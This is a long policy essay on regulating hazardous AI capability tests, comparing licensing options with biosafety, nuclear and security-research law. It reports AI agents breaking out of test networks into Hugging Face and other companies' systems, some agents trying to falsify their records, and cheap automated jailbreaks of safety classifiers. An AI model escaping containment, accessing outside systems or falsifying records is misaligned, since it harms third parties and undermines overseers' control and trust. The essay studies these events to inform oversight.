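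Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that no American transparency law would have covered the recent incidents. He seems right about most of them, since nobody was injured. OpenAI's break-in is less clear because METR found that some agents had looked for ways to falsify their records, and the exception for evaluations might not apply, since ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the agents' behavior amounted to deceiving OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

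New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, it largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July if the incident fell outside the definition.

Federal officials can still investigate after an accident under more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Consumer law is poorly suited to a break-in at a company that was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the harm occurred, though it could apply if an AI company misled its users about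 safety.

### Models lent to governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026 that cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, developers supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and CAISI can use classified facilities for sensitive tests. By spring 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

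These agreements resemble an exemption because they name a trusted tester and a purpose, but no law forbids the developer from giving the same model to someone else. The agreements also don't give CAISI authority over the developer's own tests, so if CAISI thought a lab's test network was unsafe, it could say so and perhaps refuse to take part, but it couldn't order the lab to stop.

Britain relies on a similar arrangement. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI gets access to the main frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He did not rule out making such testing compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law would have to specify whether it covered only the model or also the tools, passwords and network access that turn it into an agent. Including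 these would make the law much more useful, because the July incidents depended on the models' access as well as their knowledge.

### The June order and the accord

In the spring of 2026, the White House was considering mandatory vetting of models before release. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to federal drug approval. The executive order that followed in June instead called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

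Critics say the voluntary review has become a licensing system anyway. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the government then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products may not feel free to decline the review.

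The comparison with a licence is fair in that officials have shown they can refuse or withdraw permission. But unlike a licence applicant, a company can't read the standard it has to meet and has no clear right of appeal. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Even if the system amounts to licensing, it licenses only releases, so a lab can remove a model's refusals or fine-tune it for hacking months before the government's 30-day period begins. The system may even increase hazardous testing, since a company that expects officials to examine its model will want to find the worst results first. The extra testing is probably good for safety if the company's test environment is secure.

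The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, deals more directly with their internal controls. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

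The auditors will start a month before anyone has settled what they should check. The delay might not matter much, since a new auditor can spend January learning how a company works. A bigger concern is that each company chooses its auditor. Accountants have a similar conflict of interest, but they also have professional standards and a regulator that can punish them. The accord is also voluntary and covers only six companies. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not one of them.

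If the January standards include network isolation, a named person with the power to stop a test, and a duty to report escapes, the accord could come close to the rules biologists follow. It would still have no equivalent to the threat of losing permission to do the research, unless the government found another way to apply pressure.

### Nuclear secrets

The United States has a true trusted-actor rule for one kind of dangerous knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about how to design and make nuclear weapons, which it calls Restricted Data. Only people with a suitable clearance and a need to know may see it, and they must work in approved places. The Energy Department decides who qualifies and can revoke a clearance. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to harm the country can go to prison for life.

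An AI lab therefore can't write a realistic nuclear weapons test by itself, because it doesn't have the answers and most of its staff could not lawfully see them. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts tested Anthropic's models in a classified environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that uncleared staff could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

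It makes sense for people who know the secrets to judge how dangerous the model is and for those who know the model to fix it. But the arrangement requires Anthropic and everyone else to take part of the result on trust.

The law could also cause problems for ordinary testers, because Restricted Data can be secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without seeing a classified document. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. If a model produced a correct weapon design during a test, the transcript might be a federal secret, and an uncleared tester would have no way of knowing that the design was correct.

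Extending this system to biology would be difficult. Governments created most nuclear weapons knowledge and classified it from the start, while scientists have published most of what is known about pathogens. A clearance system for virology would have to restrict information that thousands of researchers already have.

### Testing for child abuse imagery

Britain has also sought an exemption for testing whether AI models can generate indecent images of children. Making such an image is a crime there, even if the image is artificial and the person making it wants to prevent abuse. A developer that tests its image model's safeguards by requesting such an image could therefore commit the crime if the safeguards fail.

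In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to solve this problem. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for the ability to make this material. The power would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned to have experts design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. Regulations would have to supply most of the detail, including how a developer could qualify.

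Like an exemption in biology, the proposal combines a general ban with a permitted purpose, qualified testers and conditions. It has wide support because nobody needs the banned images for ordinary work. By contrast, a similar ban on hacking tools would force a government to exempt thousands of security professionals immediately.

A test for abuse imagery can also stop at the first such image, since that shows the safeguards have failed. A hacking evaluation may need hundreds of long attempts, and its most useful results may be the most dangerous. Rules for authorised hacking tests would therefore have to specify in much more detail how the tester runs them.

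### Protection for good-faith researchers

Security researchers have long sought protection from American computer crime law, which can treat well-meaning outsiders as criminals. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security.

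The policy works somewhat like a weak safe harbour. It guides federal prosecutors but does not change the criminal law. A state prosecutor can still bring charges under state law, the owner of the computer can still sue, and a later administration can change the policy.

The policy would also fit the July incidents poorly, because it protects people who deliberately examine a system for flaws to make it safer. OpenAI wasn't studying Hugging Face's security, and its agents took passwords and private code for their own purposes. The company could say it ran the test in good faith, but the damage came from a different activity.

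Outside researchers who test AI models have sought a separate protection under copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works, but officials can grant exceptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters requested an exception to let researchers bypass a model's protections to look for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research was valuable but thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own services, such as the power to close an account, rather than from the Act.

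That reasoning may be legally correct, but it leaves outsiders with little protection. A company can freely remove the safeguards from its own model, while an independent researcher who looks for the same dangers can lose access or face a legal threat. Some companies promise not to pursue researchers who follow their rules, which is useful except when a researcher is about to publish something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

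### When a test reaches someone else's computer

A lab can let its models attack a network that it owns. Professional hackers who test other companies' defences get written permission from each target, usually with a list of what they may test. OpenAI had good reasons to test its models, but it still needed Hugging Face's permission and did not have it.

That doesn't make OpenAI guilty of a crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and a company whose agents escape may not have intended them to reach anyone. The argument that there was no intent is stronger in Anthropic's case, where a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had similarly entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords that it treated as part of the test, as Soares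 notes.

A model's belief or intention has no clear legal status. The model is not a person, so a prosecutor would have to prove what people at the company knew or wanted. The warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in May and June would be important evidence. If staff kept running a test when they knew that its agents were attacking outsiders, they would struggle to argue that the next attack was an accident. Knowing that agents had broken through an internal barrier is weaker evidence, though it makes the company look careless.

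Carelessness matters more in a civil case. A victim suing for negligence would argue that the company had not taken reasonable precautions, and the company could not rebut that by showing it honestly wanted to make AI safer. Useful evidence would include how the company isolated the test, who was monitoring it, and why it restarted on 7 July. The victim might still have trouble recovering its costs, because American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

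Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The law lets the owner or lessee of an affected computer sue for damage, so the nonprofit's right to sue may be one of the first things in dispute.

Europe's product liability rules raise a similar question, because a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked in an interview with Soares whether an AI company should only have to say that it never wanted the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. A court that took the second approach would currently have to piece together a standard of proper containment from voluntary guidance and the companies' own rules.

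## Whether elicitation should need a licence

A court that judges an escape afterwards has to work out what careful testing would have looked like. Under a licensing system, a public authority would settle much of that beforehand, because a lab would need its approval to begin hazardous tests. Supporters mainly want to protect people outside the lab. Opponents point out that these tests are how anyone learns what a model can do, and that requiring a licence could make the tests slower and rarer.

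### Who is asking for what

Few campaigners for stricter AI rules have proposed requiring a licence to test. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, 15 people signed a letter to President Trump published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. They included staff of Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the research groups FAR.AI and Palisade Research. They called the break-in a warning shot and wanted the government to investigate it with independent auditors. They also wanted rules on evaluating models before release, releasing dangerous models, and disclosing internal capabilities, tests and incidents. None of this would require a lab to get permission before a test.

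The next day, dozens of groups came closer to calling for a licence in a letter to Congress, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They objected that companies can run consequential tests without enforceable standards for containment or independent oversight, and asked Congress to consider stronger legal safeguards for testing as well as development. A licence would be one such safeguard, but they did not propose one by name.

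Most demands for government approval concern release. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that Humans First, a conservative movement, wrote to Trump in May 2026, and that his former strategist Steve Bannon called mandatory testing and government approval a "must". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues that a developer should not decide alone whether to deploy a dangerous model, and recommends safety cases, in which the developer presents evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards, so the auditor would hold the licence, not the lab.

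Some biosecurity researchers would rather reward testing than restrict it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends liability protection for developers that submit their models to testing and address the risks it reveals. It also recommends requiring independent biological tests of any model the US government buys or deploys. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in demand for them, but it also knows how hard it is to get access.

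OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their incidents by making repairs and inviting reviews. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", CyberScoop reported. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). They were not asking for a testing licence, though their request could lead to much stricter controls than one.

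Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said AI safety needed open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. He did not call for restrictions, even though his company was the victim. Other sceptics object to AI regulation more generally. A coalition letter published by Independent Women (2026) in March urged Congress to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, but it predates the July break-ins and does not cover licences for tests.

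### Who bears the risk

A company that runs a hacking test can use the results to make a model safer or to sell a better one. The public may benefit too, but if agents escape, much of the damage falls on people who never agreed to the test. Those affected in July included Hugging Face and its users. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service.

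The courts could correct this by making companies pay for the damage, but only if a victim notices the break-in, traces it to an AI lab and proves that the lab was careless. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed anything. A damages award is also little use against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The July incidents were small enough for the companies to pay for, so they support stronger liability at least as well as they support a licence. The case for a licence depends more on what the next models could do.

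The effect of SecureBio's proposal depends on its wording. It would encourage testing if it protected developers from some claims over a released model, provided they had tested the model and fixed the problems. But if it protected them from claims over the test itself, the victims of an escape would be worse off than they are now.

Supporters of a licence can also point out that the lab judges its own purpose and precautions. The OpenAI staff who let ExploitGym continue after the alert of 27 June worked for the company that wanted the results. An official reviewer would not have had that stake. The reviewer might also have missed the flaws that let the agents out, but could still have asked whether every task had a solution and what would make staff stop the run. Those questions might have prevented some of the trouble.

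Supporters also argue that governments license other dangerous technologies during development. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American examples that a system for approving AI models could follow. A nuclear power company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to operate it. Aviation officials certify an aircraft's design separately from its production. Drug regulators review a medicine through several stages of testing.

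The drug example supports requiring a licence for only some elicitation. An American company can usually study a new compound in its own laboratory without the drug regulator's approval for each experiment, but it needs permission before it gives the compound to people. A multiple-choice virology test is closer to the laboratory stage, while testing an agent that has hacking tools and a possible route to the internet is closer to a human trial, because a mistake can hurt people outside the company.

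### Punishing those who look

Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One removes its model's refusals and spends a month testing whether it can break into networks. The other runs a few easy tests on its finished product and puts it on sale. If hazardous elicitation needs a licence, only the first company has to apply, admit inspectors and risk a suspension, while the second saves money by not finding out what its model can do.

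The careful company's tests matter to the public because attackers can get past safeguards for little money. mattsbiodefense describes an automated attack, developed by Britain's AISI, that on average drew harmful responses past Anthropic's classifiers 25.5% of the time and past a classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 75.6% of the time. The attack cost $210 to $330 per system.

Making testing compulsory would stop companies from avoiding the licence by not testing. The EU already requires testing for the most powerful models, so a licence there would penalise careful companies less, though a company could still choose undemanding tests. The United States has no general duty to test. Unless it introduced one alongside a licence, the objection that licensing penalises careful companies would be close to decisive.

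Large developers also have commercial reasons to keep testing, because they want to sell hacking skills to security teams and avoid the embarrassment of a dangerous release. A licence would probably deter few of their most important tests, although it could delay them, and a suspension that left the model in use would carry its own risk. People with less money and less to gain would be the most likely to give up testing.

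### Large companies and independent evaluators

Large companies can more easily afford secure premises, paperwork and specialist staff. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues spoke to people working under the select agent rules. They found that some institutions had stopped supporting the research because of its cost and administrative burden. Many had limited staff numbers in their select agent programmes or reduced places for visiting scientists, which left fewer people with the training. Delays had also led researchers to move to unregulated topics. Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to say how common each problem was, and describe the cases as illustrations.

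They also found that reviewers have to examine every proposal to find the few that fall within a rule. Legislators could easily miss this work if they count only the projects that need approval. An AI lab might have to classify hundreds of harmless tests to show which ones did not need a licence.

Independent evaluators usually get days rather than weeks with a model, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio adds that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of testing and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. If approval for each test took a month, the company could release the model before the evaluator began.

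A licence requirement would be especially likely to discourage independent researchers from checking whether tests such as ExploitGym are valid. mattsbiodefense points out that these checks are needed but that nobody has much incentive to do them. The researchers also couldn't treat the cost of a licence as part of launching a product, as a developer can.

A licence could also work in evaluators' favour. Charnock and colleagues explain that wider access takes up company staff's time and raises security risks. An evaluator might, for example, carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, including staff screening, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire automatically. If a public authority had already checked an evaluator, a company would have one less reason to refuse access. But the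 company could still refuse, so a licence without a right of access might add to evaluators' expenses without giving them anything to test.

### What the select agent rules cost research

The best-known attempt to measure how much the biological rules hindered research is *Effects of the USA Patriot Act* (2010), by a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and compared the counts with American research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

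| Pathogen | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, notes that annual publications on the regulated agents rose markedly under the rules, as did funding. New scientists took up the work, although many did not stay. The research also spread to more institutions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the rules had concentrated it in a few large laboratories. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* emphasised the cost, while CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that the laws had not stifled the research. Both descriptions fit the data, because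 there was more research but each paper cost more.

The table overstates the effect of the rules, because the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive to study. Dividing by its increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may be too high. Morse objects that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies in high containment. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The sudden increase in biodefence funding after 2001 could by itself have lowered the number of papers per dollar, because new laboratories spend heavily before they publish.

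Morse is not a neutral critic, since he worked for the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that drew up the framework for the original rules. But his objections are reasonable, and the researchers acknowledged that their data were weak. The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of the public benefit of such research, since one good vaccine is worth more than a dozen minor findings.

Surveys that Morse cites are similarly mixed. In 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated. That survey could easily have missed scientists who had left the field because of the rules, and they would probably have been less likely to agree.

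Higher costs would affect AI evaluators unequally. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so a fivefold increase would bring it to $840, which OpenAI would hardly notice. Delays and staff time would matter more to OpenAI, while a university group might struggle with the expense as well as the delays and staff time. The spread of anthrax research to new institutions offers only limited reassurance, because the government was paying for much of the expansion. If AI tests required a licence and small evaluators got no funding, fewer institutions could end up running them.

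### Whether a regulator could keep up

A regulator that licensed elicitation would need staff who understand the tests. The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly on regulation and compliance, according to figures that mattsbiodefense takes from a Future of Life Institute newsletter. Those people, at most 36, could not review every hazardous experiment at every developer in Europe.

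Regulators might be able to run a licensing scheme if it covered only the most dangerous work. The US select agent programme oversees about 230 institutions, far more than the number of companies training the most capable models. Finding experts whom those companies have not already hired would be harder than handling the volume of applications. AISI has recruited such experts for its own tests, but it would need more staff to examine tests run by others.

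Even with enough experts, written criteria could go out of date as quickly as a list of dangerous models. In a May 2026 letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued against rules aimed at individual models. Officials may also never find one clear line to write into a rule on biology. SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, as models help with more of the steps towards a weapon.

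These are good arguments against tying a licence to a model's name or its score on one test, but weaker ones against licensing an organisation for a type of work. A requirement to check the network before an agent starts hacking would still apply to a new model, although the standard for passing the check would have to rise. But the regulator would need to know which tests were dangerous enough to require a licence, and often nobody knows that before running them.

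### American constitutional law

The First Amendment could limit a licence requirement in the United States because AI models run on code and mostly produce text. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with AI safety and support requiring government approval for dangerous models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles. They examine approval for training and release, and the classification of AI research as secret. They do not consider a licence specifically for tests, but much of their reasoning also applies to one.

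The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case, a federal court gave some protection to the human-readable code of an encryption program whose author wanted to publish it. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train AI models, but probably not the weights, which are machine instructions that people can't read or discuss in any ordinary sense.

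If a court did treat the licensed activity as speech, the licence would be an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts sometimes allow these, but they expect clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must justify a refusal. The administration currently reviews models using unpublished criteria, which would be hard to defend as clear standards.

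The legal standard would also depend on whether the rule singled out a topic. A rule that covered tests on any topic would have to be substantially related to an important government interest. One that singled out a topic, such as pathogens, might have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Mark and Scher think preventing biological weapons could meet even that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations.

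Under this reasoning, requiring a licence to run hacking agents on a network should be fairly easy to defend, because the rule regulates what the machines may do. Requiring a licence to ask a model questions about viruses would be harder to defend. This is awkward for biosecurity, since the transcript is often the main hazard in a biological test.

A ban on publishing the results would be the hardest to defend in court. Mark and Scher consider classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to overcome that presumption by showing that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and it failed. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government would lack hard evidence of AI's destructive power. The July break-ins provide some evidence of harm, but a judge would probably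 not consider stolen passwords irreparable damage to the nation.

### Authority and delay

A licence created by the president without Congress might not survive in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general authority over what AI models can do. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act would be enough, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict dangerous products.

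The ordinary procedure for making federal rules is slow. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version can need another 90-day review. Together, these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Officials may also need clearance for a new form to collect information from companies. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

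Congress could exempt the regulator from most of these procedures, and the law already allows shortcuts for emergencies and for military or foreign affairs. But without public comments, the regulator might not learn that a rule accidentally stopped a university from testing a harmless model until the university complained. It would be better to put lasting duties in the rule and leave technical details to guidance, as long as the guidance didn't become a secret set of rules.

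### Competition from China

A licence could also put American companies at a disadvantage. In a letter published in August by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators warned that sudden government action through a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. They also said the company that OpenAI's model had breached needed a Chinese model to investigate because American models' refusals got in the way.

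The letter is a better argument against unpredictable rules than against licensing. Customers would barely notice a licence for internal tests unless it delayed the product, and a company can plan for a delay if it knows the licence terms. The difficulty with the investigation came from refusals in released models, which a testing licence would not cause or fix. The single rise in a share price may also have had other causes.

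American rules would still not cover tests run abroad. In July, according to mattsbiodefense, the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a specialised model it had built to find jailbreaks that draw dangerous biological help from other companies' models. But OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, and a rule that made tests like OpenAI's safer would have protected other American companies even without covering the Shanghai laboratory.

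### An illustrative calculation

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many escapes a licence would prevent and how many useful tests it would stop. A simple calculation shows how the two trade off. The quantities are:

- *B*, the harm that an average test averts, for example by showing that a model needs stronger safeguards
- *p*, the chance that a test leads to an escape
- *H*, the harm an escape does
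- *r*, the share of escapes that a licence prevents
- *c*, the share of planned tests that a licence deters
- *K*, the cost of licensing for each test that labs would otherwise have planned

Without a licence, each planned test is worth *B* − *pH* on average. With a licence, only a share 1 − *c* of the tests goes ahead, and each has a smaller chance of an escape, *p*(1 − *r*). The value per planned test is then (1 − *c*)[*B* − *p*(1 − *r*)*H*] − *K*. The licence is worth having if this is larger than the value without it, which simplifies to:

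*pH*[1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)] > *cB* + *K*

The left side is the harm from escapes that the licence prevents by making some tests safer and stopping others. The right side is the lost benefit of the tests it deters, plus the cost of the system.

Suppose that *B* is 10, *p* is 0.02, *H* is 100, *r* is 0.5 and *K* is 0.2. The left side comes to 1 + *c* and the right side to 10*c* + 0.2, so the licence pays only while *c* is below about 9%. If it deters 5% of tests, it gains 0.35 units per planned test. If it deters 20%, it loses 1 unit. Changing one assumption at a time moves the limit a long way:

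| Assumption | Licence pays if it deters fewer than |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 8.9% of tests |
| Chance of an escape is 1% | 3.2% |
| Chance of an escape is 4% | 22.5% |
| Chance of an escape is 10% | 96% |
| Licence prevents 80% of escapes | 14.6% |
| Licence prevents 10% of escapes | It never pays |
| A test averts 50 units of harm | 1.6% |

When the chance of an escape is 10%, the average test does as much harm as good, so deterring it causes no net loss. A licence therefore makes more sense for long hacking exercises, where an escape is more likely, than for quizzes.

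Anthropic's records offer a rough comparison for the 2% figure, which is not a measurement. The company's first search found about one incident per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a test of roughly 940 runs would have a 2% chance of causing an incident, and one pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks would be almost that long. The repairs since July should have lowered the risk, but more capable models may raise it again.

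The calculation treats all tests as equally valuable, but they aren't. Losing 20% of tests might do no harm if the licence deterred only careless repetitions of old ones, while losing 1% could be too much if it deterred the one outside evaluator who would have noticed what the company had missed. The calculation also leaves out delayed tests, although a result is much less useful if it arrives after the release.

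Averages also hide the worst cases. A very small chance that an escaped model causes a catastrophe could outweigh everything else in *H*, but the chance that a test prevents a catastrophe could also outweigh everything else in *B*. The formula also doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and those who are hurt. Hugging Face might reasonably object to a test that harmed it, even if the test was good for the world on average.

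The comparison also sets a licence only against doing nothing, although a government has less burdensome options. Suppose a duty to report every internal breach prevented 30% of escapes, deterred no tests and imposed a burden of 0.05 units per test. With the other figures unchanged from the original example, the net gain would be 0.55 units per planned test, more than from a licence that prevented half of all escapes but deterred 5% of tests.

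## What the terms of a licence could be

A government could regulate hazardous tests in four ways, one of which is to require labs to report incidents. The lightest option requires labs to publish what they do, and the strictest allows only a few sites to run the tests.

| Design | Model in another field | What it would demand | Effect in July 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention | Publish test methods, results and safeguards | Very little, since OpenAI published an account anyway | Nobody can stop a test |
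| Registration with incident reports | British rules for the safest genetic modification | Register once, then report accidents and near misses | Officials could have heard in May that agents were getting out | Depends on labs noticing and reporting |
| Full licence | US select agent rules | Pass inspections and get approval for the riskiest tests | An official would have had to agree to the restart on 7 July | Delays and deters useful tests |
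| Designated sites | Smallpox virus | Take the riskiest tests to an approved site | ExploitGym would have run elsewhere, but training would not | Queues, and one break-in could expose several companies' models |

### Publishing the tests

A disclosure rule could follow STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts. Under STREAM, a developer reports the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. It also reports which results would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, whether it set those criteria before the test, and how long staff had to study the results before release. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer sends it to an independent body such as AISI, which adds a statement to the public report.

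STREAM covers only question sets on chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests. It assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. Its checklist also has no question about containment, so OpenAI could have completed every line of a cyber version for ExploitGym while its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

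### Registering and reporting

A British laboratory that does only the safest class of genetic modification must notify the regulator of its premises and report serious accidents, but it can start work as soon as the regulator acknowledges the notification. An AI lab under a similar rule would register its test sites but not need approval for each test.

Much would depend on how the licence defines an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois use the same narrow definition as California. Under that definition's deception category, a lab may not know whether it has to report until someone has done the investigation that a report is meant to start. Arnold and Llerena would instead require labs to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, and security failures, even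 if nobody was hurt.

Other proposals differ in the systems they cover. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends a legal duty to report, but only for deployed systems, so it would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, want standard rules on what to report, to whom and when for incidents involving models that companies use internally, but the deadlines are still to be decided. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses, building on the reports that select agent laboratories already file. The registry would cover biological work that uses AI, not tests of models.

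A reporting category for near misses would have made the most difference in 2026. A regulator that heard in May about the first escapes at OpenAI would have had at least six weeks to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also have needed the power to act on the answers. Arnold, of the legal research group LawAI, wants officials to be able to investigate serious incidents as well as receive reports.

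### Inspecting and approving

Even an inspector might not have found the agents' second way out before OpenAI's tests restarted. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the select agent programme does not appear to use outside auditors for any of its inspections. They thought federal inspectors mostly knew enough to do the job, but one of the former officials they interviewed said inspectors often can't keep up with the latest techniques. GAO had suggested that the programme learn from countries such as Britain, where inspectors get more advice from outside experts.

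An AI regulator would need such advice even more, because containment methods can become obsolete within months. Many of the best advisers work for labs or test firms, so the regulator would have to bar them from advising on applications by their employers, clients and competitors. Replacing the inspectors with private auditors would be quicker, but would create the same conflict of interest as the White House accord.

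### Moving the tests to a few sites

Only two laboratories in the world may hold smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, and the World Health Organization inspects both. The chemical treaty's single small-scale facility applies a similar idea to nerve agents. In Britain, AISI would be the obvious site for AI tests. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI's accident in July also shows that government testers can make serious mistakes.

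Designated sites would do little about the risks that arise during training. OpenAI's agents first tried to get round their network limits during training runs, and a government test site is unlikely to have enough computers to run a leading company's training. This design therefore suits a short hacking test much better than months of development.

### Five tiers for pathogen data

A regulator could also combine the designs and apply the strict ones only to the most dangerous work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a system for data, sorting newly created pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

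| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern, which is true of most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | The provider manages and logs access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals infect new hosts or escape detection | The user's identity is accredited |
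| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | The specific use has approval |
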